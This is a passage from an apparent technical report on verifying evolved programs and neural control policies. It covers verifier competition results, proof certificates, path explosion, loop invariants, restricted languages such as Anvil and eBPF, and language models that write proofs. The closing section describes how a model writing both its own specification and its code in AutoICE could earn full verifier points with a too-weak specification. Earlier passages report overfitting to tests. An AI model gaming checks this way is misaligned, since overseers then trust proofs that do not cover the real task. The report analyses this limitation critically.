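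Two other benchmarks are meant to catch such errors. SoundnessBench contains networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary gradient searches rarely find. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks, so every answer is known in advance. Four tools got all 100 right. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, got 59 of 60 right and one wrong, its only recorded error in the main track.

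### Wrong results in 2026

The next table shows the top three tools in the main track of VNN-COMP and in SV-COMP's overall ranking for C programs.

| Tool | Contest | Credited results | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | VNN-COMP | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | VNN-COMP | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | VNN-COMP | 2,679 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | SV-COMP | 16,550 | 10 (3 false proofs) |
| CPAchecker | SV-COMP | 21,632 | 4 (no false proofs) |
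| Symbiotic | SV-COMP | 16,158 | 5 (3 false proofs) |

The leading tools rarely give an answer that the organisers know to be wrong. But the table can't show which field has the more reliable verifiers, because SV-COMP catches errors that VNN-COMP would miss.

Other tools did worse. The thirteen tools in the VNN-COMP main track had 1,135 results marked wrong. Agate, an unfinished tool, accounts for 955 of them, and its developer partly blames a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The total doesn't separate false proofs from invalid or missing counterexamples. Beyer and Strejček list errors only for the medallists in each category. JBMC won the Java category despite giving 13 false proofs alongside about a thousand correct answers, and iekke came third in the category for multithreaded programs despite giving 22 false proofs.

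Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a coding agent. Its 3,108 answers contain no known errors, which is good evidence that it is reliable but not a proof. The 3/N rule would put its error rate below 0.1% if the queries were a random sample and every error came to light, but neither condition holds.

### Proofs that another program can check

A better safeguard is to have the verifier produce evidence that a separate program, called a validator, can check. SV-COMP calls this evidence a *witness*. For a violation, the witness describes how to reach the error. For a proof about a loop, it typically gives the invariant, which in the steel-mill loop could be "r is never negative". The validator then only has to confirm that the invariant holds at the start, still holds after each pass and implies the property. This is usually much easier than finding the invariant,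 and SV-COMP gives a validator 5 minutes of processor time for a proof, compared with 15 for the verifier.

When the rules require a witness, a correct answer earns no points until a validator confirms it. ESBMC-kind, which came second in the largest category, gave 7,273 correct answers that earned points and 2,456 that no validator confirmed.

There are no proof witnesses yet for memory safety or for the tasks that focus on floating-point numbers and arrays, and those for termination are still being tested. So for an evolved numerical heuristic, there may be no independent check on the proofs that it runs safely or on the proofs about its decisions.

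Validators make mistakes too. UAutomizer, which competes as both a verifier and a validator, confirmed 11 incorrect proof witnesses out of about 74,000 that it judged. CPAchecker rejected 131 correct violation witnesses. These counts are approximate because the contest often decides whether a witness is correct by a vote among the validators.

Some evidence is simple enough for a very small program to check. On the second path of the steel rule, the solver had to show that r < 2m and r/2 > m can't both hold. These are equivalent to 2m − r > 0 and r/2 − m > 0. Adding the first to twice the second gives 0 > 0, which is impossible. The multipliers 1 and 2 are therefore a complete *proof certificate*, which a checker can confirm by multiplying and adding exact fractions, regardless of how the solver found them.

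The same idea works for networks, but the verifier needs such evidence for every case it splits off, and a hard query can produce very many cases. VNN-COMP requires counterexamples but not proof certificates, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal.

Proof assistants such as Lean apply this idea to mathematics in general. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step, so a language model can write the proof without anyone having to trust the model. The engineer still has to trust the kernel, the statement of the theorem and the translation of the policy into the assistant's language. A person can check that translation by eye for the seven-line Borg function, but a program has to do it for a network with thousands of weights.

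### Faults that no proof checker can find

A valid proof is useless if it proves the wrong property, and this problem affects evolved programs and neural policies equally. The stalled steel-mill controller and the ACAS Xu collisions are examples.

A verifier's answer can also be wrong about the real system because the model of the environment is wrong. In the server-room example, cooling of 0.5x shrinks the temperature error by 30% a minute. If a clogged filter cuts the cooling to a third of what the policy orders, the error instead grows by about 3% a minute, and a room that starts 1 degree too warm passes the 2-degree limit after 22 minutes. The proof is still valid for the model but not for the real room, whether the policy is a program or a neural network.

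Supporters of evolved programs can reasonably reply that readable code makes it easier to notice what the specification left out. For example, a reader who sees the division in the Borg function can tell that requests of zero need to be ruled out, but would find no such clue in a network. But an automatic check can also catch unguarded divisions, as it did in the steel-mill audit.

The best-documented failures were found by running the code. The steel-mill stall appeared in simulation, and it took a search tool to find the traffic that demand pinning handles badly, even though people could read both rules. In both cases, readable code helped people explain the failure and propose a repair afterwards, which is valuable but different from finding the failure.

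Reading the code also helps most with requirements that relate to something visible in it, such as a division, a constant or an odd branch. Nothing in the Borg function would remind a reader that large jobs must not wait forever. No experiment seems to have measured how much reading the code helps. One could remove a known requirement from a specification, give some engineers the code and others only a simulator of the same policy, and count how many in each group notice the missing requirement.

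## How much of the advantage survives as evolved programs grow?

The seven-line Borg function and the three-path steel rule are easy to check. A 600-line program is much harder for both readers and tools to check, and a search can produce one if its score rewards good packing or short delays without penalizing length. How much of its advantage a program keeps depends on what is added as it grows, and some properties suffer far more than others.

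### How large evolved programs are

Novikov and colleagues give the limits of 20 lines for FunSearch and hundreds for AlphaEvolve as typical figures, not measured lengths. In the AlphaEvolve announcement, they go further and write of evolving "entire codebases". The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) also evolves complete programs instead of one component inside a fixed solver.

Evolved decision rules have mostly stayed much shorter. Two of the cache heuristics that Dwivedula and colleagues evolved have 29 and 50 lines, and their rule for moving data into faster memory has six. These rules are short partly because they call a hand-written library of about 3,500 lines, which keeps the moving averages and percentiles that the rules use. The length of the evolved part therefore understates how much code someone has to trust.

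*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of growth. It reports on 121 searches of 100 iterations each, run with four search systems on six mathematical tasks in Python and ten programming-contest problems in C++. In the median mathematical run, the best program ended 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numeric constants. The C++ programs ended at about their original length, but they were large to begin with, and the published edits to one of them reach past line 600.

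In genetic programming, an older technique that mutates code at random, programs have long tended to *bloat*, meaning that they keep growing without getting better. These 121 searches show little sign of bloat, although they ran for only 100 iterations, while AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples. A search can also favour short programs, and AlphaEvolve lets users add a simplicity score assigned by a language model. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), program length and complexity can also help keep the stored programs diverse, which should leave some short ones to choose from.

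An edit's content may matter more than its length. Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to sort every edit into nine types. Changes to constants were the most common, but edits that added or removed an outside library were the most likely to raise the score, with odds of improvement 3.58 times those of other edits. However, there were only 104 such edits, and the model was unreliable at recognising this type. One of them replaced a three-line placeholder with 127 lines built on JAX and Optax, two machine-learning libraries. A verifier that follows every call would have to deal with both libraries as well as the new lines.

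### From a thousand paths to a billion

A program with ten independent two-way branches in a row has 2^10 = 1,024 paths, and one with thirty has about 10^9. At a millisecond per path, checking them all takes one second for ten branches and 12 days for thirty. If the thirty-branch program grows by a third and its branches increase in proportion, it has forty branches and the check takes 35 years. Because of this *path explosion*, even modest growth can make a program impractical to check with a tool that follows every path separately.

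A loop can cause the same problem in a few lines. One of the schedulers that Dwivedula and colleagues evolved runs jobs with deadlines on rented cloud machines. Spot machines are cheap, but the provider can take them back at any moment, so the scheduler has to judge whether they are currently scarce. In simplified form, the code for this is:

```
streak = longest = 0
for available in last_18_ticks:
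    if available:
        streak = streak + 1
        longest = max(longest, streak)
    else:
        streak = 0
scarce = average < 0.35 or (longest < limit and average < 0.5)
```

The loop looks at the last 18 ticks, the moments at which the scheduler made a decision, and finds the longest unbroken run of available spot machines. The average is the share of all past ticks at which a spot machine was available. Each of the loop's 18 availability tests can go either way regardless of the earlier results, so the loop has 2^18 = 262,144 paths. Checking them at a millisecond each takes a little over four minutes. Changing a constant is the most common kind of edit, and if a search changed the 18 to 40, the check would take about 35 years, although the program would be the same length.

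### How tools avoid listing the paths

After the loop, the program keeps only two numbers, the current streak and the longest one, so most of the 262,144 paths differ in ways that no longer matter. Across all possible histories, these numbers take only 100 different pairs of values. A tool that merges paths whenever both numbers match needs about 1,200 steps for the whole loop.

Paths in real programs rarely end in exactly the same state, so tools usually merge them by recording the difference in a formula. After the first tick, the streak is "1 if a spot machine was available, otherwise 0", and the tool carries this single expression forward instead of two cases. The formula grows roughly in proportion to the number of ticks. The SMT solver still has to account for the separate cases, but it can use one failed combination to rule out many others. Merging helps least when each path computes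 something different and the property depends on all of it, as in the short program that folds an interval ten times.

The property may also make the loop irrelevant. The scheduler always classifies spot machines as scarce when the average is below 0.35 and never does when it is 0.5 or more. The loop's result, and so the 262,144 histories, matter only when the average is at least 0.35 but below 0.5.

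A *loop invariant* avoids unrolling the loop at all. Here a useful one is

0 ≤ streak ≤ longest ≤ number of ticks examined

Before the loop starts, every number is 0, so neither the current streak nor the longest streak exceeds the number of ticks. At each step, if a spot machine was available, the current streak and the number of ticks both go up by one, and the longest streak rises if necessary, so both streaks stay within the number of ticks. If none was available, the current streak drops to 0. Checking these two cases proves that the longest streak never exceeds the number of ticks, for a window of any length.

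Invariants can also prove relations between decisions. Suppose two histories are identical except that the second has spot machines available at some extra ticks. The scheduler should call the second history scarce only if it also calls the first one scarce. At each tick, spot machines are available in both histories, in neither, or only in the second, so there are 3^18, or about 387 million, possible pairs over 18 ticks. Checking them all at a millisecond each would take four and a half days. Instead, a verifier can run the two histories side by side and show that the second one's streak and longest streak are always at least as large as the first one's. This takes three checks, one for each possibility at a tick. The second history's average is also at least as large, so the last line of the code satisfies the requirement for a window of any length.

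However, someone or something has to find the invariant. The first invariant above is true but useless for the second property, because it concerns only one history. Dwivedula and colleagues point out that general-purpose verifiers need a lot of help with each program, including invariants, arguments that loops finish, and statements of which data a function leaves unchanged. A language model could draft these, since a sound checker would reject a wrong draft, but a search may need a new invariant each time it rewrites a loop.

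*Function contracts* do for calls what invariants do for loops. A contract states what a function requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its result. A tool verifies the function against its contract once, then uses the contract in place of the function's body wherever other code calls it. Suppose a program calls ten functions in a row, each with ten independent branches. It has 2^100 paths from beginning to end, or about 10^30. With contracts, the tool checks 1,024 paths in each function, or 10,240 in total, plus the code that connects the functions.

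This is modular verification, and it is the best reason to think that code can grow and stay checkable. It suits evolutionary search particularly well because, after an edit to one function, only that function needs a new proof, as long as its contract still holds. A retrained network usually has to be verified again from scratch.

A contract must be strong enough to prove the property, though. "Returns a cut between 0 and the mill's limit" is enough to prove that a steel controller never overloads the mill, but not that it ever finishes a slab. Contracts also become long and fragile when functions change shared data, because each contract has to account for what other functions may have done to that data. Tool support is uneven too. The newest format for software proof evidence can record function contracts, but Beyer and Strejček report that the 2026 verification contest did not accept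 them because too few tools supported them in time.

### Small test programs and real software

That contest, SV-COMP, gives the broadest evidence on how well verification works on larger code. In 2026 it had 36,402 tasks in C, and verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. The results page of SV-COMP (2026) groups the tasks by property and by the origin of the programs. It doesn't list program lengths, but most of the programs in the middle column below are small tests, and those in the last column come from software that people use.

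| Property | Best score on test programs | Best score on real software |
|---|---|---|
| The program never reaches a marked error | Bit operations 92%, loops 74% | Linux drivers 78%, Amazon's C library 60%, Intel's TDX module 7% |
| No integer overflow | Main group 80% | uthash 93%, BusyBox 14%, coreutils 7% |
| No memory errors | Linked lists 92%, other heap data 69% | uthash 87%, Linux drivers 63%, coreutils 11% |
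| The program always stops | Bit operations 96%, control flow 88% | uthash 84%, Linux drivers 78% |

The percentages are shares of the maximum points, not of the tasks. Because wrong answers lose points, a tool with a low score may still have solved some tasks correctly. Each figure is the score of the tool that did best on that group, so the table overstates how well an engineer would do with any single tool. For example, UAutomizer, the overall winner for C, scored 0 of 100 points on BusyBox.

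For memory errors and overflow, the drop is steep in BusyBox and coreutils, two collections of Unix command-line tools. These programs handle text, files and memory in ways that a scoring function for machines never would. Intel's TDX module, which isolates virtual machines from each other, is also very different from a half-page heuristic. But real code isn't always hard to verify. The best tool earned 50 of 54 points for proving that uthash, a single-file hash table, is free of overflow. Linux drivers are often long, yet the best tool scored 78% on them. This is perhaps because many of these tasks check whether a driver calls the kernel's functions in a permitted order, which makes most of the driver's data irrelevant.

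Some of the test programs look more like policies. One group simulates elevators, mine pumps and email systems, with the control logic and its surroundings in one program, and CPAchecker earned 927 of 929 points on it. Programs in another group repeatedly read an event and choose a response through long lists of conditions on stored values, and the best score on these was 67%. The best score was only 23% on programs that engineers had translated from circuit designs, which update a large stored state in an endless loop. A controller's stored state may therefore be a better sign than its length that it will be hard to verify.

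None of these results come from evolved programs. People wrote most of the code or generated it with other tools, and language models may write code that is easier or harder to verify. The time limit also matters more during a search. An engineer can let a verifier run for a whole day on one finished program, but spending 15 minutes on each of 10,000 candidates would take a single processor core 104 days.

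### The cost of a full proof by hand

When automatic tools fail, people can write the proof themselves and have a computer check it. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C do what a separate specification requires. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the kernel's own proof and the rest into reusable tools and methods.

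At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, one person would need about three weeks to verify a 50-line heuristic and about nine months to verify a 600-line program. The estimate is crude, because a kernel is full of pointers and shared state and most heuristics are not. Language models that write machine-checked proofs may also have reduced the work a great deal since 2009. Even so, it makes sense to do this once for a program about to go into service, rather than for every candidate in a search. The seL4 team also designed the kernel with the proof in mind, whereas an ordinary search selects programs only by their score.

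Specifying correct behavior is a bigger obstacle than the effort a proof takes. People can write down the correct result of a kernel call in advance, but not the best object for a cache heuristic to evict, because that depends on future requests. A proof about a heuristic will therefore nearly always cover only a few chosen properties, however much effort goes into it.

### What matters besides length

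*Persistent state* makes limits on a single decision only a little harder to prove. The verifier can treat each stored value, such as an average between 0 and 1, as another input and prove the limit for every value in its range. This sometimes produces false alarms about impossible states, such as a longest streak of 30 in a window of 18 ticks, which the invariant above rules out. State makes behaviour over time much harder to verify, because the verifier has to track how the state changes. The scheduler's 18 remembered ticks alone have 262,144 possible combinations, not counting the job's progress or deadline.

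*Heap data* means data structures that grow while the program runs, such as linked lists. These structures have no fixed size, so a verifier has to reason about lists of any length. Code that manages them can also contain double frees and similar faults. Many policies don't need to manage such structures themselves. Dwivedula and colleagues keep them in the hand-written library and argue that engineers need to verify each part of it for execution safety only once. They used the same 74 lines of set-up code in all 32 of their cache experiments.

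*Nonlinear arithmetic* can be a problem even in code without branches. One of the evolved cache heuristics, for a storage workload from Meta, measures how intensively an object is used. In the simplified version that Dwivedula and colleagues publish, it divides the object's access count by the time between its insertion and its last access, then multiplies the result by the logarithm of the count. If a new object has a count of 1 and has not been accessed since its insertion, that time is 0. With integers, dividing by 0 can crash the program. With floating-point numbers, the division gives infinity, and multiplying infinity by the logarithm of 1, which is 0, gives NaN ("not a number"). A cache cannot rank an object whose score is NaN, because every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false.

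The full program has 50 lines and may well guard against this. A verifier can easily check whether it does, since interval analysis flags a divisor that might be zero. Relations between inputs and outputs are harder to verify. For example, the same heuristic divides by the logarithm of an object's size, so larger objects get lower scores, other things being equal. A person can prove this for sizes above 1 from the fact that logarithms increase. Many SMT solvers have no built-in rules for logarithms, but an engineer can supply that fact as a contract for the logarithm function.

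Floating-point rounding lowers SV-COMP scores even on test programs. The best tool got 43% of the points on assertions about floating-point code. CBMC, which models rounding bit by bit, scored −785 because it lost more points for wrong answers than it gained for right ones. No active team supported its entry, and a current version set up by its developers might do better.

*Library calls* are a serious problem unless the library has a trustworthy contract. A contract for a logarithm or a maximum fits on one line. For the 127-line program built on JAX, someone would have to write contracts for numerical optimisation routines, and useful contracts would be hard to prove. The translator in the steel-mill audit failed on far simpler helper functions.

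*Tuned constants* often interfere with understanding a program more than with verifying it. A weighted sum of 300 inputs has 300 constants and only one path. A tool can compute its exact range with a few hundred multiplications, but no reader could explain the sum. If the constants are thresholds, each one may add a branch, and a program made of weighted sums and thresholds is effectively a neural network.

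A proof can sometimes cover a whole range of constants. The last line of the steel rule returns 0.8m when r is at least 2m. If k replaces 0.8, the cut is km, and for any k between 0 and 1 this is at most m, which is less than r. Both safety limits therefore hold for every such k, so a search can tune k within that range without a new proof. But km is a product of two unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear, and with hundreds of constants a solver might not finish.

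Pelleriti and colleagues found that tuning a program's constants can produce much of the improvement that a search makes in its later stages. They took 36 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only the constants, with 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of them. The tuned program was at least as good as the best program of the whole run in 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the two. Engineers could therefore try stopping a search early, verifying the program for a range of constants, and tuning within that range. Nobody seems to have tested this on schedulers or controllers. The tuned program would still need fresh test cases. On the contest problems, two of the four search systems produced programs that overfitted on at least 30% of the problems Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored with hidden tests.

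An *embedded learned model* removes much of a program's verification advantage over a neural network. Suppose a scheduler calls a network to predict how long a job will run. A tool for programs usually can't analyse the network efficiently, and a tool for networks can't analyse the scheduler. A contract can connect the two analyses: the network verifier proves that the prediction always lies between 0 and 3,600 seconds, and the program verifier assumes that range. Alternatively, the code can clamp the prediction to the range and handle NaN, so that the range holds whatever the network outputs. For properties that depend on accurate predictions, the combined policy is at least as hard to verify as the network.

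### An answer for each kind of property

The table gives a rough grade for each kind of property, assuming that the network is an ordinary feed-forward one and that both policies do the same job.

| Property | Short program, up to about 50 lines | Program of several hundred lines | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution safety | Usually provable, but with no advantage over a network | At a disadvantage if the code manages memory or calls large libraries | Measured on ordinary C; inference for evolved programs |
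| Limits on a single decision | Probable advantage, especially with many inputs | Most of it survives if functions have contracts and the arithmetic stays simple | Examples for short programs; inference for long ones |
| Relations between decisions | Some advantage if tools can translate the code | Mostly lost without invariants or contracts written for the purpose | Measured on the steel controllers; inference for longer programs |
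| Behaviour over time | Small advantage, because the environment causes much of the difficulty | No clear advantage | Scattered results on different tasks; mostly inference |

As programs grow, limits on a single decision remain the easiest to verify because they can be checked one function at a time. Once a function's output range is proven, the proof for the next function can use it. A final line such as min(cut, limit) can even enforce the limit regardless of the code before it. Like Borg's filter, that line would work equally well on a neural network's output.

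The advantage shrinks fastest for relations because they involve pairs of paths, so ten more independent branches multiply the cases by about a million instead of a thousand. A good invariant can avoid this growth, as it did for the spot-machine loop, but that required an argument designed for that one property.

The grades for long programs also depend on how large the competing network would be. Network verifiers have proved properties over whole regions of the input space for networks with five or six inputs, and a job that needs 600 lines of code probably depends on more. If so, both the program and the network get harder to verify as the job grows, and the program could keep a relative advantage even where nothing has been proved about either.

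No published study seems to have followed evolved programs as they grew and tried to verify each version. A researcher could do this with the 10,672 programs whose full source Pelleriti and colleagues have released, along with a record of which program each one came from. Few of them are policies, but proving that a program executes safely does not require defining a good decision. The researcher could run existing verifiers on every version and plot the share of successful proofs against program length, number of branches and use of outside libraries.

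## Can the search be confined to programs that stay checkable?

An ordinary evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, so its programs can become hard to verify. Engineers can restrict the language the model writes in, keep only candidates that pass an automatic proof, or have the model write a proof along with the code. Restricting the language takes the least work and is effective for execution safety. Proofs about the program's decisions take more work, and researchers have mostly obtained them for controllers of a fixed form or for single functions.

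### A language without pointers

Dwivedula and colleagues restrict the language. In their system, Vulcan, a developer writes a template that connects the heuristic to the cache or scheduler, and the language model writes only the decision rule. The rule either scores candidates, such as the objects in a cache, or computes a single number, such as how many servers to run. It keeps no data between calls and gets any averages or histories from a hand-written library.

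The model writes the rule in Anvil, a small language that resembles C++. Anvil has numbers, arithmetic, conditionals, loops with a fixed limit, and functions such as max. It leaves out several common features, and each omission rules out a type of fault:

- Without pointers or arrays, a rule can't access memory outside its own variables or free the same memory twice.
- Without heap allocation (requesting memory while the program runs), it can't leak memory.
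- Without recursion (functions that call themselves) or unbounded loops, it always finishes.

Anvil's compiler therefore only has to check that a rule follows the grammar. It needs no solver, invariants or path exploration. It then translates the rule into C in under a second, and the result runs as fast as any other C code.

One of the evolved rules decides which pages of memory to move into a faster tier. In simplified form, it is:

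```
accel = 1.0
if slow > 0.001:
    accel = fast / slow
score = fast * (1.0 + 0.55 * min(accel, 2.5))
```

Here `fast` is an average of the page's accesses that follows recent changes closely, and `slow` is one that lags. A page with a steady 150 accesses scores 232.5. A page whose fast average has just risen to 120 while its slow average is still 50 scores 278.4, so it moves first.

The compiler doesn't check whether that is a good choice. It also doesn't prove limits on a single decision, although the simple form makes some limits easy to prove by hand. For example, `min` caps the ratio at 2.5, so the score always lies between 1 and 2.375 times `fast`.

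Even the guarantee of execution safety has gaps. It depends on the library, because the compiler has only the name of each library function and the types of its inputs and output. A rule that requests the 40th entry of an 18-entry history will compile, so the library has to handle the request safely. Anvil also doesn't rule out division by zero. The memory rule avoids it only because the model wrote the test `slow > 0.001`.

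A guarantee that a rule will finish also doesn't usefully limit how long it takes. Three nested loops of a million rounds each would finish after 10^18 steps, which takes about 30 years at a billion steps per second. In the cache experiments, the evaluator stopped any candidate that took more than 100 seconds on its sample of requests, but passing that test doesn't prove that a candidate will stay within the limit on other requests.

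### How Linux checks code before running it

Linux solves a similar problem with eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the running kernel. Its uses include network filters and, since 2024, processor schedulers. eBPF programs may use pointers, so checking the grammar is not enough. Before the kernel accepts a program, a verifier follows its paths one instruction at a time and tracks what each register can contain, including the range of its values. It rejects the program unless it can show that every memory access is in bounds and that the program ends.

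To limit path explosion, the verifier skips the rest of a path that reaches an instruction in a state it has already covered. It gives up after processing a million instructions. Without this skipping, the 18-tick loop in the spot-machine scheduler would exceed the limit, because its 262,144 paths involve about half a million loop rounds with several instructions each.

The verifier also rejects some safe programs because the ranges it tracks don't capture many of the relations between variables, so an evolutionary search would lose some good candidates. eBPF also has no floating-point numbers. A rule with ratios, like the Borg function, would have to use scaled integers, which have their own rounding errors and can overflow.

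A verifier that accepts more programs is harder to get right. In 2020 and 2021, security researchers found errors in the eBPF verifier's range calculations that let an accepted program take control of the kernel. Anvil's compiler is only about 3,500 lines long and does no range calculations. Dwivedula and colleagues add that Anvil rules out memory leaks, while eBPF and Rust do not.

Neither Anvil nor eBPF proves that every waiting task eventually runs. Linux enforces this at run time. If an eBPF scheduler leaves a task waiting too long, a watchdog removes the scheduler and restores the default one. The same watchdog would work for a neural policy.

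### What the restriction costs

A search limited to simple programs could miss the best ones. Vulcan's developers saw this with the cache heuristic that could choose only among eight objects picked by a standard rule. When that rule was first-in, first-out, the best evolved version cut misses by at most 0.19%. Unrestricted code cut them by 1.2% to 13.66% on the same workloads, after the researchers repaired its faults by hand.

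That experiment let the program evict only one of eight candidate objects. Anvil restricts how the program is written but lets it score any object in the cache. The eight-candidate result is therefore evidence against limiting which objects a program can evict, but not against requiring it to be written in a simple language.

The spot-machine scheduler is a better test of the language. Over 21,600 simulated jobs, Vulcan's scheduler saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with a simple greedy rule. That is about 4.9 times the savings of the best hand-designed scheduler and 1.7 times those from an unrestricted search with the same budget. The 4.9 figure is large partly because the hand-designed scheduler is a weak baseline, which did worse than the greedy rule on 52% of the jobs. The comparison with the unrestricted search seems to rest on one search of each type, so luck may explain part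 of that gap.

Much of this success comes from the hand-written library. When the researchers removed its averages and histories, the savings fell by a factor of about 2.6, to roughly $2.70 per job, compared with $4.31 for the unrestricted search. The restricted language therefore needed the library to outperform unrestricted code.

In a harder version, where the scheduler can also move a job between regions, Vulcan saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search. One function decides whether to move and another then chooses the destination, so the scheduler can't decide to move because one particular region looks attractive. Vulcan's developers acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding new interfaces for decisions that depend on each other.

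Results for caches were mixed. Vulcan evolved a separate heuristic for each of 32 combinations of workload and cache settings. Compared with nine established algorithms, its heuristic was the best in two combinations and among the top three in 13. In the simulator, the heuristics took about 13 times as long to run as first-in, first-out. For memory pages, a rule evolved on an emulator beat a strong hand-designed system by 14.2% on real hardware for the workload used in the search, and matched it on the other workloads.

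Each search cost only $5 to $15 in model fees. How much the restriction hurts seems to depend less on banning pointers than on whether the developer's interface and library provide what the rule needs. None of the experiments proves anything about decision quality. For example, Anvil can't guarantee that a job meets its deadline.

### Keeping only certified designs

A check on the grammar can't show that a spacecraft stays below a speed limit while docking, because that depends on how the craft moves over time. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) puts a proof check for such properties inside the search. Each candidate in its docking task is a list of 24 numbers. Some set the controller, which computes thrust as a weighted sum of position and velocity. The rest set a Lyapunov function V, which is the certificate and has to shrink at every step.

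The goal is the shortest docking time that the certificate can prove. In the server-room example, V = x² shrinks to 49% of its value each minute, so a room that starts within 1 degree of its target is within 0.02 degrees after 11 minutes. The docking bound works the same way for position and velocity in two dimensions. The certificate must also show that the craft stays within a speed limit that decreases near the target, so it covers both safety and progress properties.

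V also has to be positive everywhere except at the target. The checker proves this by rewriting it as a sum of squares, for example:

2x² + 2xy + y² = 2(x + y/2)² + y²/2

Both squares have positive weights, so the sum is positive unless x and y are both zero. The checker tests the shrinking condition the same way. It uses exact fractions, so rounding can't produce a false proof, and a check takes milliseconds. For the best design of each method, a generator then turns the same numbers into a Lean proof without using a language model.

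Jain and colleagues ran 20 searches in two versions to find out whether the check has to be inside the search. Both versions used random mutation instead of a language model and ranked candidates by how well they performed in simulation. The first version, which reserved half the places among the survivors for certified designs, produced 515 certified designs out of 10,120, with new ones in every run.

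The second version kept whatever had the lowest simulated cost, and none of its 10,120 new designs had a valid certificate. The starting population contained certified designs, but they were gone after the first generation. The researchers then tried to find new certificates for the 9,399 controllers that passed a quick numerical check, and succeeded for 2.

The other 9,397 controllers may still be safe, because a certificate of another form might exist. But the experiment is strong evidence that a search can drift away from provable designs, and that a proof attempt at the end may come too late. It also shows that a pass-or-fail result can guide a search without indicating what to change, as long as the search keeps mutating designs that already passed.

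Certified designs can still perform well. In separate docking experiments, language models ran the whole search, and the three newest models found certified controllers with simulated costs between 0.73 and 0.76. A textbook controller, which nobody had tuned for this measure, had a simulated cost of 1.31, and the researchers found no certificate for it.

The language models contributed less than these figures suggest. In the main docking experiment, the two strongest models reached median bounds of 38 and 38.5 steps, compared with 152 for random mutation. A classical optimiser that also chose the certificate to suit the goal reached 40, and the researchers detected no difference between it and either model.

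The main limitation is that the search only adjusts the numbers in a controller and a certificate whose forms the researchers fixed in advance. It never writes or changes code. A certificate for an evolved program with branches would have to hold for each branch, and a new branch might require a new form of certificate.

The proofs also depend on a simplified model of motion. In a second task, the craft chases a target that tries to escape, and the certificate guarantees that it will get within a certain distance. When the researchers switched to a more accurate model, every design they rechecked still had a certificate. But for the six designs with the tightest bounds, the guaranteed distance grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7, apparently because the search had tuned them to the simplified model.

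A search over small neural networks could also apply the rule of keeping certified candidates, although each check would usually take longer than for a weighted sum.

### Proofs written by language models

Language models can also write the parts of a proof that automatic tools cannot find. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) evolves C programs together with annotations that state what each function requires and guarantees. Frama-C, a verifier for C, scores each candidate, giving one point if it can read the annotations and another if it can prove them. The model combines pairs of candidates and revises some in response to the verifier's messages, with at most about 40 calls per task.

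On 68 small tasks in two sets, the best success rate was 90.36%, compared with 85.36% for the best rival method. Luo and colleagues also tried descriptions that state only what the function should do. On 12 such tasks, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 88.33% of attempts with evolution and 65% with a simple loop that keeps repairing one program. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 83.33% and 81.67%, so evolution added little for the stronger model.

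Most work on verified code uses languages designed for proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026) contrasts the two main types. In Dafny and in Verus, a verifier for Rust, an SMT solver does much of the proof, and the model adds hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the model must build the proof from explicit steps. The table shows recent results for all three.

| Benchmark | Language | The model writes | Solved |
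|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, small functions | Lean | Code and proof | 176 of 189 (93%) |
| AlgoVeri, classical algorithms | Dafny | Code and proof | 65 of 77 (84%) |
| VeriContest, programming-contest problems | Verus | Proof only | 13.95%, in one attempt |
| Vero, projects with several modules | Lean | Code and proof | 27 of 43 (63%) |

The first two results come from *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026), which presents a method that evolves code and proof together. On Verina, the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code solved 136 and 149 tasks, while the best earlier published method had solved 38. Progress has been fast; Jain and colleagues note that the best model in Verina's own evaluation proved only 4.9% of the tasks in one attempt without feedback.

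A lack of feedback may also explain much of the low VeriContest figure. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.5 had one attempt per problem and no chance to correct it. The same model wrote correct code for 92.18% of the problems, so proofs are clearly harder for it than programs. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports a similar gap when models had many attempts. The share of programs that passed tests rose quickly towards 100%, while the share with a proof rose much more slowly.

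*Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) is a closer parallel to evolutionary search. In it, language models invent an algorithm and prove in Lean how fast it works. The algorithm has to find the best string of n bits by submitting strings and receiving their scores. The proof bounds the average number of submissions for every problem in a class. This bound is a progress property with a time limit. The pipeline never compares algorithms by running them.

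To obtain the bound, the model defines a distance from the goal on a scale from 0 to 1. It proves that each submission has a probability of at least p of reducing this distance by at least ε, and that steps in the wrong direction are rare enough. The average number of submissions is then at most 4/(εp), by a general theorem. For example, if ε is 1/100 and p is 1/50, the limit is 20,000.

Of 15 runs with leading models, 12 ended with a complete proof. In one case, the model found an algorithm that needs on the order of n² submissions on a problem where a standard evolutionary algorithm needs exponentially many. Some of the bounds are loose. For a simple algorithm that needs on the order of n log n submissions, the model could prove only a bound of n³. On another problem, the bound improved from n³ to n² after Lehre supplied one extra inequality.

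These are optimisation algorithms, not schedulers, and the problems they solve have exact mathematical definitions. Still, they show that a model can change an algorithm's structure and prove something about its performance, which neither Anvil nor the docking search attempts.

### Who checks the specification?

In AutoICE, the model writes both the specification and the code. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the model specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A function that replaces every number with zero meets this specification, so it would get full points from Frama-C. The model is instructed to stay consistent with the original description, but AutoICE's score doesn't measure whether it did. The 90.36% is therefore the share of programs that match their own annotations, some of which may be too weak.

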